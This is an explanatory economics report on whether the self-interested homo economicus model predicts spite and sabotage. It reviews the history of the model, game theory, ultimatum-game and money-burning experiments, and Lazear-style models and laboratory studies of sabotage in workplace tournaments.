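# Does Homo Economicus Predict Spite and Sabotage? What the Economics Literature Says

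## What do economists mean by homo economicus, spite and sabotage?

Homo economicus, mock Latin for "economic man", is the imaginary person in most economic models. He knows what he wants, which is more money and goods for himself in return for less work, and he picks the best option open to him. Economists use him to predict how people will respond to prices, wages, taxes and rules.

People sometimes accept a loss to make others worse off. A driver chases a stranger who cut in front of him and rams the stranger's car, wrecking his own. A clerk stays late to hide a file from a colleague who is up for the same promotion. Economists call the driver's act spite because he does not stand to gain from the harm, and the clerk's act sabotage because it could help the clerk win the promotion. Whether homo economicus would do either depends on the assumptions made about him.

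### Rationality and self-interest

Homo economicus combines two separate assumptions, and arguments about him often go wrong because someone attacks one and thinks they have dealt with the other.

One is rationality, which Rodriguez-Sickert (2009), in *Homo economicus*, states as two conditions on a person's preferences. They are complete if the person can compare any two outcomes, either preferring one or finding them equally good. They are transitive if, say, someone who prefers coffee to tea and tea to water also prefers coffee to water. A rational person then chooses whatever leads to the outcome they rank highest. Economists can usually express such a ranking as a utility function, a rule that gives a higher number to whatever the person prefers, and describe the person as maximising that number. When the person cannot be sure what an action will lead to, they attach a probability to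 each possible result and pick the action with the highest utility on average. The number records only the ranking and does not measure pleasure. The two conditions put no limit on what a person may rank highly, which could include destroying other people's property.

The other assumption is self-interest. Homo economicus cares only about his own material payoff, meaning the money or goods he gets, not how he feels about what others get. He would accept a deal that pays him $1 and pays a colleague he detests $1,000. He would also accept one that pays him $1 and costs his best friend $1,000. The assumption makes him indifferent to others, not nasty as people tend to picture him, so he would spend nothing on hurting anyone unless he gained something by it.

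Rationality does not imply self-interest, as Rodriguez-Sickert stresses. Economists add assumptions about preferences because, if they assumed only consistency, they could explain any act as maximisation and no behaviour could count against the theory.

### From Mill's wealth-seeker to Wicksteed's trader

The idea of homo economicus goes back to John Stuart Mill, who wrote in his *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (1844) that political economy deals with man "solely as a being who desires to possess wealth" and who can judge which means will get it. Mill included two other motives, dislike of work and the wish to enjoy expensive things now, because they always accompany the pursuit of wealth and slow it down. He wrote that no political economist "was ever so absurd" as to suppose that people are really like this. He wanted to study one cause at a time, as astronomers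 had done with the forces that together move a planet. His opponents in the historical school of economics coined the name, which they meant as a criticism.

Spite falls outside Mill's hypothesis. His man always prefers more wealth to less, except when laziness or a desire for luxury leads him to choose otherwise, and someone who gives up his own money to hurt another person does so for neither reason. The hypothesis does allow for harm done for gain. Mill lists, among the things wealth-seekers do, making laws to stop people taking one another's property by force or fraud, and nobody would need such laws if the desire for wealth never led to harm.

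Philip Wicksteed loosened the assumption in *The Commonsense of Political Economy* (1910). He argued that a business relation does not require either party to be selfish, only that neither acts for the sake of the other. A trader may be thinking of his family, a charity, or anyone else except the person he is trading with. Wicksteed called this "non-tuism", from the Latin *tu*, "you". His best example is the trustee, who gains nothing from the estate he manages but will often bargain harder for it than he would for himself, because he does not feel free to be generous with someone else's money.

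Martin (2026), in *Talking Tuism and Ruminating on Rules*, gives the modern example of a shopper buying cans for a food bank. He looks for the best price, and when a can costs 99 cents he does not hand over a dollar as a kindness to the shop. The purchase is non-tuistic, even though its purpose is charitable, because he is not trying to benefit the shop. Pure self-interest is therefore a special case of non-tuism. The ordinary model of a competitive market, where buyers look for the lowest price and sellers for the highest, can work with non-tuism, which is the weaker assumption.

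Wicksteed was discussing kindness, but the same exclusion covers malice, because a trader who wants the other man to lose money is taking him into account. So the non-tuistic trader is neither kind nor spiteful to the person he deals with, though he may be spiteful to a third party. For example, he may bargain without any concern for the seller over paint that he intends to throw at his neighbour's door. Wicksteed's comparison of hard bargaining to a game in which each man is intent on "raising his score against the other's" fits this idea poorly, because someone who keeps score that way does care how the other man is doing.

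Philosophers have used similar models of people. David Gauthier, who tried to ground morality in rational self-interest, models people as taking no interest in one another's well-being. He calls them "non-tuistic", a word he took from Wicksteed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls assumes that the people who choose the principles of a just society are also mutually disinterested and feel no envy, so none of them would accept a loss merely to see others have less.

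### Did economists ever mean selfishness?

Hudík (2015), in *Homo Economicus and Homo Stramineus*, argues that economists did not mean a selfish person by homo economicus, and that critics who refute selfishness are attacking a straw man (the *stramineus* of his title). The classical economists wrote of a desire for wealth, but wealth can serve any purpose, and one of them, Nassau Senior, pointed out that money can satisfy a man's vanity or his public spirit. The marginalists of the late nineteenth century shifted attention from motives to the allocation of scarce goods. In 1938 Paul Samuelson defined the model by observable choices alone. In his version, someone who picks one thing when he could have had another will pick the other only when the first is unavailable. Since then, on Hudík's account, the standard model has not referred to any motive.

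Hudík concedes some exceptions. Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1881 that every agent is "actuated only by self-interest", and John Cairnes once equated the desire for wealth with self-love. He treats Cairnes's remark as a slip of the pen and Edgeworth's as a view that economists soon dropped.

By contrast, Boitani (2026) argues in *Homo Economicus, Selfishness, Ethics and Economics* that many economists still embrace rational egoism. He says that since the 1960s George Stigler, Gary Becker and James Buchanan have extended it well beyond markets, Buchanan to politics and Becker to nearly all human behavior. Boitani acknowledges that Becker later allowed a person's utility to include the welfare of others, but regards this as an expanded form of selfishness. He also notes that Edgeworth knew people are not always selfish but thought the assumption suited war and contracts.

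Much of this disagreement is over what to call the model. Hudík is right that the axioms don't assume selfishness. But he also grants that anyone who applies them has to specify what goes into the utility function, and that this step probably provides almost all of the explanation. Whether the model predicts spite depends on that step. Hudík denies that economists typically put selfishness into the utility function. Rodriguez-Sickert agrees with him about the axioms but thinks that, for working neoclassical economists, homo economicus has become selfish in practice. The laboratory literature supports Rodriguez-Sickert on this point, because experimenters stating what standard theory predicts in a game played for money nearly always assume that players want the money for themselves.

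### Spite and the acts next to it

Economists who write about spite often borrow a classification from biology. In 1964 the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton sorted social acts by their effects on the actor and the recipient. He measured those effects in fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring, while economists measure them in money or goods.

| | The other person gains | The other person loses |
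|---|---|---|
| The actor gains | Cooperation: two colleagues share a car to work and split the petrol | Selfishness: a driver slips into the parking space that someone else was waiting for |
| The actor loses | Altruism: a woman gives a kidney to a stranger | Spite: a man gives up his evening, and risks a fine, to scratch a neighbour's car |

Homo economicus stays in the top row. Costless harm falls between the rows. It lowers another person's payoff and leaves the actor's own unchanged, as when someone sends a tourist the wrong way though the right directions would have taken just as long. Self-interest gives homo economicus no reason for or against doing this.

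An act counts as spite only if the actor ends up worse off once all the consequences are counted. A shopkeeper who spends $300 prosecuting the theft of a $10 shirt loses money at first, but if this deters other thieves he may come out ahead, which would make the act selfish. Aggressive drivers may likewise gain a reputation that benefits them elsewhere. Economists who want to observe spite therefore prefer anonymous, one-off experiments, which rule out later rewards.

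Gains and losses also have to be counted in money or goods. If the pleasure of scratching the car counted as a gain, the spite cell would be empty by definition, since anyone who scratches a car on purpose presumably wants to.

### What makes an act sabotage

Early writers on labour used "sabotage" to mean workers deliberately slowing down in response to low wages. The usual definition now comes from the labour economist Edward Lazear, who in 1989 applied the term to costly actions by one worker that "adversely affect the output of another". Taken literally, this definition would cover smashing a colleague's machine out of pure hatred.

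*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) adds the missing motive, which is that a saboteur damages a rival to improve his own chance of winning. In a contest, people spend effort or money to win a prize and cannot get it back if they lose. The contestants' chances of winning add up to one, so anyone who lowers a rival's chance raises somebody else's, and in a two-person contest it has to be his own. In the 1890s, for instance, the owner of the National Cash Register Company employed salesmen only to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling, which kept the market open for his own machines.

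Sabotage has a material motive, which separates it from what Chowdhury and Gürtler call nastiness, the behaviour of people who destroy others' money in experiments without necessarily gaining anything. The motive also separates it from punishment, since people usually punish because someone has broken a norm or behaved unfairly, and often expect no material benefit. Sabotage and punishment can be hard to tell apart. Burma's military rulers presented Aung San Suu Kyi's house arrest around the 1990 election as punishment, but Chowdhury and Gürtler class it as sabotage because the rulers had bent the norm to remove a rival.

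Motives are hard to observe, since a worker might delete a colleague's file out of either ambition or dislike. The practical test is whether he would still do it if he had nothing to gain. If the firm stopped ranking the two against each other, a saboteur would stop deleting his colleague's files, but a spiteful worker would continue.

### Some game theory

Because harm involves at least two people, economists usually analyse it as a game, a situation in which each person's result also depends on what the others do.

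An action is dominated if some other action leaves the player better off whatever everyone else does. Suppose two neighbours can each put $10 toward a street lamp, and every $10 buys light worth $6 to each of them. Paying leaves a neighbour $4 worse off whether or not the other pays, so it is a dominated action for homo economicus. Yet if both paid, each would get $12 worth of light for $10. Cases like this led Amartya Sen to call the purely economic man "close to being a social idiot", a remark Boitani quotes with approval.

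In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only his own strategy. A game can have more than one such equilibrium. Two drivers who meet on a narrow lane pass equally well whether both keep left or both keep right. Each arrangement is an equilibrium, because a driver who switches sides on his own will crash.

Some Nash equilibria rest on threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose Ann can offer Ben either $50 or $1 out of $100, and both get nothing if he refuses. If Ben plans to refuse $1, Ann does best to offer $50, and his plan costs him nothing because she never offers $1. Neither gains by changing course alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if Ann did offer $1, Ben would take it if he cared only about money. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium because it requires every threat or plan to be worth carrying out when the moment comes, even at moments the players never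 expect to reach. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, Ann offers $1 and Ben accepts. If he refused, he would be paying $1 to take $99 from Ann, which would put him in Hamilton's spite cell.

In the full version, which economists call the ultimatum game, Ann may offer any amount. Boitani calls the outcome in which a selfish responder accepts €1 "the Nash equilibrium" of that game. More precisely, it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, since any split can be a Nash equilibrium if the responder would refuse any smaller offer.

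Economists apply these tools to whatever the players want. The sums above predict what Ben and the neighbours will do only if they care about nothing but dollars. Boitani, following Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, points out that when players care about each other's payoffs, a game structured like the street lamp one can gain an equilibrium in which both cooperate.

### Three readings of the model

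Suppose a salesman could pay someone $50 to wipe a colleague's client list. The two work in different towns, so he would not gain the customers she loses.

Suppose the salesman cares only about his own material payoff and earns a commission on his own sales. His colleague's results do not affect his pay. Wiping her list would cost him $50 and gain him nothing, so he leaves it alone. Homo economicus therefore commits neither spite nor sabotage when his rewards do not depend on other people's results.

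Now suppose the firm promises a $1,000 bonus to whichever of them sells more. If wiping the list raises the man's chance of the bonus from 50 to 60 per cent, it is worth $100 to him on average. He pays the $50 to do it, provided that any other costs, such as the risk of dismissal, come to less than the remaining $50. His preferences are the same as before, but the new contract gives him a reason to harm his rival. Lazear modelled this situation, in which rewards depend on rank and homo economicus will commit sabotage if the expected gain exceeds the cost. He still does not act out of spite, because he stops as soon as the harm no longer benefits him.

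Hudík's reading is wider than either of these, since it keeps rationality and drops self-interest. The salesman may want anything, including to see her fail, as long as his preferences are consistent. If he values her failure at more than $50, he will pay that much for it even on straight commission. Economists disagree about whether to call that rational. The wide model permits spite but does not predict it, because it fits a salesman who would spend $50 to restore her list just as well. Predicting what he will do requires knowing how much he dislikes her, in dollars, and that figure can only come from evidence about actual people.

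## Would a self-interested agent ever pay to hurt someone for nothing?

For homo economicus that figure is zero, since he cares only about his own money, and a simple game shows what follows. Two strangers sit in separate rooms with $10 each. Each can pay $1 to destroy $5 of the other's money. They decide at the same moment, neither will ever learn who the other was, and they will not meet again. One of them works out how much he would have at the end:

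| | The stranger leaves his money alone | The stranger destroys $5 of it |
|---|---|---|
| He does nothing | $10 | $5 |
| He pays $1 to destroy $5 of the stranger's money | $9 | $4 |

Destroying leaves him $1 poorer whatever the stranger does, so it is a dominated action, like paying for the street lamp. He does not have to guess what the stranger will do, which is the hard part of most games.

The table leaves out the stranger's money because homo economicus ignores it. He would refuse to pay $1 whether it destroyed $5 or $5,000 of that money. He would not pay even one cent, because that would leave him a cent worse off. A spiteful person, by contrast, should destroy more often when the harm is bigger or the price is lower.

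The same result comes out of a more general formula in *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects*, which models a one-shot game where two players decide simultaneously whether to destroy part of each other's money. A player's utility is

U = (1 − bα)π + (S + Rα)x − cx

Here π is his own money, α is the probability he gives to being attacked, and b is the share he would lose if attacked. He sets x to 1 if he destroys and 0 if he does not, and destroying costs him c. S is the satisfaction he gets from destroying, and R is his wish to hit back at someone he expects to attack him. For homo economicus S and R are both zero, which leaves (1 − bα)π − cx, so he does best with x = 0 whenever c is above zero. Expecting an attack lowers the amount he expects to take home, but it does not change his choice because destroying does not protect him.

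The argument holds only if he cannot earn a reputation by destroying the money and if, unlike the salesman competing for a bonus, he is not paid for finishing ahead.

In neoclassical economics, the mainstream tradition that models people as maximisers, a spiteful act is irrational only for someone who cares about nothing except money. Critics often leave out this condition and say that the theory makes spite irrational in general. Van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014), in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*, partly blame this confusion on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, who assumed that everyone was after money in order to keep the problem simple and did not derive this from their axioms.

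### When the harm is free

If destroying the stranger's $5 costs nothing, the two rows of the table become identical, so either choice is a best choice for homo economicus.

When harming someone costs nothing, a self-interested person is indifferent, so economists need a tie-breaking rule to predict what people will do. If indifferent people leave others alone, nobody destroys anything. If they toss a coin, half of them destroy, and if they always choose to destroy, everyone does. Self-interest is compatible with all three outcomes, so no amount of costless harm can refute it. But costless harm does show which way people lean, since even a faint liking or dislike would break the tie.

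In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) gave 48 students at Maastricht University repeated chances to harm others at no cost to themselves. They call this spite, but under this report's definitions it is costless harm. The students took part in 16 auctions, in groups of three that changed from one auction to the next. Everyone first submitted an opening bid for each of the 16 items. Then, one auction at a time, the experimenters announced the highest opening bid and asked everyone for a final bid, which could not be lower than their opening one. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest final bid. The losers could then buy an identical item at a fixed price.

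Suppose the opening bids are 100, 60 and 40 units, with 100 units worth one euro. If nobody changes their bid, the top bidder wins and pays 60. If the lowest bidder raises his bid from 40 to 99, the winner pays 99, which is 39 units more. The lowest bidder risks nothing by doing this, because the top bid cannot be lowered and his own stays below it. He loses the auction either way and can still buy the item at the fixed price.

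The victim saw a high price but could not tell whether it came from honest competition in the opening bids or from someone pushing it up at the end. Subjects therefore could not take revenge.

Of the 768 final bids, 383 stayed below the announced top bid, so those bidders were not trying to win and could affect only what the winner paid. Of the 48 subjects, 45 were in this position at least once. Six of them never raised their bid, and 5 always raised it to one unit below the top, the most harm they could do without winning. Fourteen did no harm at least half the time, and 13 did the maximum at least half the time. Nearly 70 per cent of the bids did either no harm or the maximum. Men and women behaved alike, and subjects were no more likely to do the maximum harm when there was more money to destroy.

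Kimbrough and Reiss argue that indifferent people would have spread their bids evenly between their opening bid and the top one. Bids instead clustered at the two ends, which shows that most subjects were not choosing at random. This is weaker evidence against self-interest, because a self-interested person can break ties by any rule, including always bidding one below the top. Still, it is hard to see why anyone would choose that rule unless he wanted the winner to pay more. Kimbrough and Reiss also checked the obvious alternative, that subjects were following the textbook advice to bid the item's value to them or the fixed price if that was lower, but neither figure accounted for the bids.

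According to Live Science's *The Science of Spite Explained*, some subjects told the researchers that they had wanted to punish people for bidding too high, or to teach them a lesson. Kimbrough replied that there was no lesson to teach, since all the opening bids were already in. He is right that punishment could not have changed anything, but people may want to punish anyway, so even harm that costs nothing to inflict may come from a grievance.

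### Refusing money in the ultimatum game

Harming someone is evidence against homo economicus only if the person doing it gives something up. In the ultimatum game, which Ann and Ben played, a responder who rejects the offer turns down his own share of the money to stop the proposer from getting hers.

Suppose the players must divide $10 in steps of five cents. A selfish responder accepts any demand up to $9.95, just as Ben would accept $1. If the proposer demands the whole $10, the responder gets nothing either way and is again indifferent. She therefore demands $10 if she expects him to accept and $9.95 if she does not. The model predicts that she will demand at least $9.95 and that he will never refuse a positive offer.

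Only the prediction about responders bears on spite. A proposer who offers half may be generous, or she may be selfish and fear a refusal. Bolton and Zwick tested this in 1995 with the impunity game, where a responder who refuses loses his own share but the proposer keeps hers. Falk reports in *Bargaining experiments* that in the last five rounds every proposer made the offer that self-interest predicts. So fear of refusal can explain much of the generous offers, but self-interest cannot explain why responders refuse.

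Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, first ran the ultimatum game. Güth recalls in Güth and Kocher (2013), *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, that psychologists had already found that people often share rewards fairly when told to divide them, and he wanted to know whether this would hold in the most basic kind of bargaining. The team gave 21 pairs of people between 4 and 10 German marks to divide. Falk's figures show an average offer of 37 per cent, and the most common offer, made by 7 of the 21 proposers, was an equal split. When the subjects came back a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers. Over both weeks they refused 8 of 42 offers, and in seven of those cases they gave up money by refusing.

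A better-known data set comes from Alvin Roth and his colleagues, who ran the game in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo and published the results in 1991. Subjects played ten rounds, each time against someone new, so a responder who refused could not expect a better offer from the same person later. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, tabulated the final round, by which time everyone had had nine rounds to learn the game. He scaled all the sums to a $10 pie:

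| Proposer's demand | Left for the responder | Offers | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.75 to $5.25 | $4.75 to $5.25 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| $5.50 to $6.50 | $3.50 to $4.50 | 67 | 55 | 12 (18%) |
| $6.75 to $9.00 | $1.00 to $3.25 | 26 | 17 | 9 (35%) |

No proposer demanded $9.95. The highest demand was $9, which one person made and the responder accepted. Homo economicus would have accepted every offer, but responders refused 21 of the 130, often giving up a considerable sum. Five of the 17 people offered $4.50 turned it down to stop the proposer from getting $5.50.

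Levine argues that these refusals are evidence against the assumption of selfishness, not against game theory. When the responder moves, he has nothing left to predict. He chooses between, say, $3 and nothing, and he takes nothing. Güth and Kocher similarly conclude that the results contradict what they call material opportunism but not rationality in a wider sense.

Some responders may have refused tiny offers by mistake, since people are probably more careless when a mistake costs them little money. But Güth and Kocher point out that carelessness cannot explain why so many people refuse substantial offers. Responders in Roth's experiment also had plenty of practice, which should have made mistakes less likely.

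Lisa Cameron tested whether people who would give up a few dollars to make a point would behave like homo economicus when more money was at stake. Her study, published in 1995, used sums of up to $100 in Indonesia, where output per person was about $670 a year. Falk reports that responders' refusals did not depend on the size of the stakes. In an American experiment with $100 at stake, some responders refused as much as $30.

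There is further evidence from games with a second round, in which a responder who refuses an offer can make a counter-offer, but the sum to be divided shrinks. In a 1989 study by Jack Ochs and Roth, responders refused 16 per cent of 760 opening offers, and after 81 per cent of those refusals they asked for less than they had just turned down. A self-interested person might refuse in the hope of getting more, but would not then ask for less.

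Most responders in Roth's final round accepted their offers. Among the Tsimané of Bolivia, responders in one study accepted all 70 offers, including five that gave them 20% of the money or less. Among the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders refused 10 of 25 offers. Homo economicus describes the Tsimané responders well and the Gnau responders badly, even though both groups played the same game.

### Anger or a taste for harm?

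These refusals may reflect anger at the person who made the mean offer rather than spite. The responder might never hurt someone who had done nothing to him.

There is good evidence that anger plays a part in refusals. Van Damme and colleagues report that responders are more likely to accept $1 out of $10 when the split comes from chance, or when the rules force the proposer to make an unfair offer. The payoffs are the same in each case, so a responder who only wanted the other player to have less would refuse just as often.

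The refusal rates in Levine's table also look like anger, since people refuse more often when proposers treat them worse, but harming the proposer also gets cheaper as the offer falls. A responder who refuses an even split gives up $1 for every dollar he destroys. If he refuses $3, he gives up about 43 cents per dollar destroyed, and if he refuses $1, only 11 cents. Someone with a mild taste for harming anybody would therefore also accept fair offers and refuse greedy ones, because of the price alone. Costa-Gomes and Zauner reanalysed Roth's data in *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States* and found that responders in all four countries put a negative value, on average, on what proposers earned. That value would be negative whether the responders were angry or malicious.

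Neither explanation fits homo economicus, who would not pay to express anger or malice. But the distinction matters for choosing the model that should replace him. If refusals come only from anger, people should leave a stranger's money alone when the stranger has done nothing wrong, and the prediction from the $10 game at the start would hold for most of them.

A cleaner test of spite has to remove any grievance, so the victim must not have made a choice that affects the person who can harm him. The two should start with equal sums, since someone who has less might destroy money to catch up. Doing harm must cost the person something, because self-interest makes no prediction when it is free. Ideally, only one of them should be able to destroy money. If both can, people may attack because they expect to be attacked, which is what R stands for in the formula above. Nobody should be able to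 find out who did the damage.

It also helps if the experiment does not seem to be about harm. A subject whose only option is to press a button that burns someone's money may press it because he thinks the experimenter wants him to. Kimbrough and Reiss raise this worry about the classic psychology experiments on cruelty. Their own study mostly avoids the problem because they were investigating why people overbid in online auctions and, as Kimbrough told Live Science, found the spite by accident. But harming others in their auctions was free. In the ultimatum game, the responder has to pay to harm the proposer, but he also has a reason to be angry. Economists have since designed experiments in which people can pay to burn the money of a stranger who has done nothing to them, and some subjects do.

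## When does it pay to sabotage a rival, and do people do it?

The salesman competing for a bonus could gain by wiping his colleague's client list or by trying to outsell her. How much homo economicus does of each depends on the size of the prize and on how burdensome he finds effort and sabotage.

### A contest with sabotage

Suppose two clerks are competing for a promotion. The one who loses stays on his present pay, L, which economists call the loser's prize. The winner gets L plus the prize spread, D. If a clerk puts in effort e and sabotage s, his expected payoff is

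L + p(e, s) × D − c(e, s)

Here p is his probability of winning and c is the cost of his effort and sabotage, which covers the hours he puts in, the trouble of hiding the sabotage and the risk that his boss finds out. He gets L and bears c whether or not he wins, and he gets D only if he wins. Chowdhury and Gürtler build their survey of the subject around a formula of this kind.

To find out how hard he will work, compare what a little more effort brings him with what it costs. Write ∂p/∂e for the rate at which his chance of winning rises as he adds effort, and ∂c/∂e for the rate at which his costs rise. A little more effort is then worth ∂p/∂e × D to him. He keeps adding effort while this exceeds the extra cost and stops when the two are equal. The same reasoning applies to sabotage, which gives two conditions:

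∂p/∂e × D = ∂c/∂e

∂p/∂s × D = ∂c/∂s

Economists call these the first-order conditions. The prize spread appears in both, so a firm that widens it to get more work out of its clerks will normally get more sabotage too. If even the first bit of sabotage costs a clerk more than it adds to his expected winnings, the second condition has no solution and he leaves his rival alone.

In a numerical example, each clerk's output equals their own effort, minus the other's sabotage, plus luck. When the clerks are level, each has an even chance of winning, and each unit of lead adds 0.02 to that chance. The spread is $100. Effort e costs e²/2 dollars and sabotage s costs s² dollars, which rises faster because a saboteur has to hide what he does.

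One more unit of effort puts a clerk one unit further ahead of his rival, which adds 0.02 to his chance of a $100 gain and so is worth $2. One more unit of sabotage is also worth $2, because it pulls his rival back by a unit. The marginal cost is e for effort and 2s for sabotage. He increases each until its marginal cost reaches $2, so he chooses e = 2 and s = 1.

His rival does the same sums, so they end up level and each still wins half the time. Each clerk makes 2 units and loses 1 to the other's sabotage, so together they destroy half of what they produce.

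Neither clerk gains by being the only one to stop. A clerk who gave up sabotage would save $1, but his chance of winning would fall from 50 to 48 per cent, which lowers his expected winnings by $2. If both stopped, each would save $1 and still win half the time, but either could then gain $1 on average by starting again. The street lamp problem has the same structure, except that people there fail to contribute instead of harming each other.

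### Why a firm might pay people more equally

*Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) argues that when pay depends on how workers compare with one another, a smaller gap between winners' and losers' pay gives them less reason to harm each other. Economists call narrowing this gap wage compression. Personnel managers often give a different reason for fairly equal pay, that it keeps the peace among staff. Lazear thought this far from obvious, because equal pay may annoy the better workers.

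The two clerks can show how this works. With a spread of D they choose effort of 0.02D and sabotage of 0.01D. Suppose the firm can sell each unit of output for $3. It also ends up paying for the clerks' effort and sabotage, since nobody would take the job unless the average pay made up for the trouble. For each clerk, the results are:

| Prize spread | Effort | Sabotage | Output left | Value of output | Cost of effort and sabotage | Net gain |
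|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $1.50 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| $100 | 2 | 1 | 1 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $0 |
| $150 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | $4.50 | $6.75 | −$2.25 |

If the clerks could not sabotage each other, the firm's best spread would be $150, for a net gain of $4.50 a clerk. With sabotage, that spread loses money and the best one is $50. Paying both clerks the same would stop the sabotage, but the clerks would also stop working. Lazear therefore concludes that the firm compresses pay without equalising it.

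Very large prizes may do even worse than the table suggests. In a survey also called *Sabotage in Contests*, Amegashie (2013) describes his own model, in which nobody sabotages rivals when the prize is small. Above a certain size, increasing the prize further leads to more sabotage but no more work.

However, firms can have reasons other than fear of sabotage to compress pay. Stewart (1995), in *Adverse Selection and Pay Equality*, gets the same result from a model in which sabotage is impossible. Firms in the model cannot tell able workers from less able ones before hiring them, and both kinds enter the same contest. Able workers prefer weaker opponents, so firms attract weaker workers by offering the smaller prize those workers prefer. The resulting pay spread is narrower than firms would offer either group separately.

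Firms can also make sabotage harder by keeping rivals apart. Lazear noted that before the break-up of the American telephone company AT&T, the firm usually chose its president from among the heads of its subsidiaries rather than from head office, where candidates could have sabotaged one another more easily. He also worried that if promotion depends on beating colleagues, aggressive people will fill the top jobs. Amegashie takes this as a reason to pay senior managers for their own results.

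### Who gets sabotaged

With three or more contestants, a saboteur has to choose a victim. Suppose a firm will promote the best of three salespeople, Maria, Tom and Paul, and Maria always sells far more than Tom. Wrecking Tom's sales wouldn't help Paul, because if Paul outsells Maria, he will have outsold Tom too. So if Paul sabotages anyone, it will be Maria.

Chowdhury and Gürtler report that in most models, the ablest contestant is the usual target of sabotage. This can be bad for whoever runs the contest, because talented people may stay out, and those who enter may hold back in the early rounds to avoid being in the lead when the others choose a target. In one model, contestants who are upset by being sabotaged help their rivals early on, or even sabotage themselves.

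Which rival it makes sense to sabotage depends on the rules of the contest. If a firm rewards everyone except the worst performer, each worker mainly needs someone to finish below him, so the obvious target is the weakest colleague. In a contest between teams, it can also make sense to sabotage the other team's weakest member if the stronger members depend on his part of the work.

Sabotage also pays less as the number of contestants grows, as Kai Konrad pointed out in 2000. Suppose the contestants are equally good, the spread is $100, and one of them can knock a single rival out of the contest. With two contestants, his chance of winning rises from a half to 1, which is worth $50. With three, it rises from a third to a half, worth about $17. With ten, it rises from a tenth to a ninth, worth about $1.11, and each of the other eight gains as much as he does without doing anything. Hard work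 doesn't have this drawback, because it helps him against every rival at once.

A firm can discourage sabotage by letting outsiders apply for a promotion. Its own staff can still compete by working harder, but they cannot easily hide the files of someone who works elsewhere.

### Raising rivals' costs

Firms in a market do not usually compete for a single prize, but they can still profit from harming one another. Chowdhury and Gürtler connect sabotage with what economists call "raising rivals' costs", citing a 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman.

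Suppose a large firm sells 1,000 units a week at $10 each and makes them for $8 each, for a weekly profit of $2,000. It persuades the government to require a new safety test, which adds $1 a unit to its small competitors' costs but only 30 cents to its own, because it spreads the cost of the laboratory over more units. The competitors cut their output or raise their prices, so the large firm can now sell the same 1,000 units at $10.80. Its profit rises to $2.50 a unit, or $2,500 a week.

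The harm is profitable if it raises the price at which the firm can sell its old quantity by more than it raises the firm's own cost per unit. Here the price rises by 80 cents and the cost by 30. If foreign firms that did not face the test had been ready to replace the lost supply, the price might have risen by only 10 cents, and the firm would have earned 20 cents less on every unit it still sold.

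Customers pay for this kind of sabotage, whereas in the clerks' contest one clerk's chance improves only if the other's worsens. The firm also gains straight away, unlike a firm that sells below cost to drive out a competitor and hopes to recover the money later.

### Does a bigger prize bring more sabotage?

It is hard to find out whether people really sabotage rivals when it pays, because saboteurs try not to leave evidence. There are plenty of anecdotes, such as a Microsoft engineer's claim that under the company's old system of ranking employees, people would "openly sabotage other people's efforts". But when Chowdhury and Gürtler reviewed the research in 2015, they found almost no field studies outside sport. Even when researchers discover damage, they seldom know what it cost the saboteur or what he hoped to gain, and they need both figures to work out how much sabotage a selfish person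 would have chosen.

In *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009), 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt competed for money in a laboratory tournament. Each group of four had one employer and three workers, and stayed together for 30 rounds. The employer chose a total wage bill of 300 or 600 talers, a laboratory currency worth half a euro cent each, and decided whether the winner would get 0, 48, 96, 144 or 192 talers more than each of the two losers. Each worker then chose an effort level from 0 to 100 and a sabotage level from 0 to 50. Each unit of sabotage reduced the output of both other workers by one unit. Luck raised or lowered output by up to 60 units, and the worker with the highest output won. In the main version, the instructions never mentioned sabotage, and workers chose two numbers, A and B.

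Effort e cost a worker e²/70, and sabotage s cost s²/20. When all workers behave alike, one more unit of effort or sabotage raises a worker's chance of winning by 1/120, because luck ranges over 120 units. If D is the pay gap between winning and losing, a selfish worker sets D/120 = 2e/70 and D/120 = 2s/20, which gives effort of 7D/24 and sabotage of D/12. He should therefore choose 56 units of effort and 16 of sabotage at the widest pay gap, and zero of both when pay is equal.

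Sabotage rose with the spread, but only about half as steeply as predicted. Each extra taler of spread added 0.041 units of sabotage, against a predicted 0.083, and 0.110 units of effort, against a predicted 0.292. The total wage bill did not affect sabotage, as the model predicts. A selfish worker would also ignore the wage bill when choosing effort, but effort was about 9 units higher when the employer chose the larger one. Workers who wanted to thank a generous employer could have worked harder or sabotaged less, and they worked harder, which also improved their chances of winning.

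The students who played employers seem to have understood that unequal pay could lead to sabotage. They offered unequal pay in 59 per cent of rounds, compared with about 85 per cent in a version where sabotage was impossible.

Two changes that would not affect homo economicus in a one-off contest also reduced sabotage. When the instructions used the words "employer", "employee" and "sabotage", average sabotage fell from 9.5 units to 7.1. When the four players could send each other messages, it fell to 4.4, and employers chose equal pay in 60 per cent of rounds, up from 29 per cent. But the messages had no clear effect on sabotage in the last round, when nobody had any future co-operation to protect, which suggests that much of the good behaviour was self-interested.

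### Marking down other people's work

Few office workers destroy a colleague's output. It is easier to criticize it to the boss. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, tested this kind of sabotage in an experiment. They had 160 students, in groups of eight, spend half an hour filling in letters, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. Each student then counted the envelopes that each of the others in the group had finished and rated their quality from 0 to 1, as did one of the experimenters. Afterwards a US Postal Service letter carrier counted and graded all the envelopes, providing a neutral assessment to compare with the students' reports.

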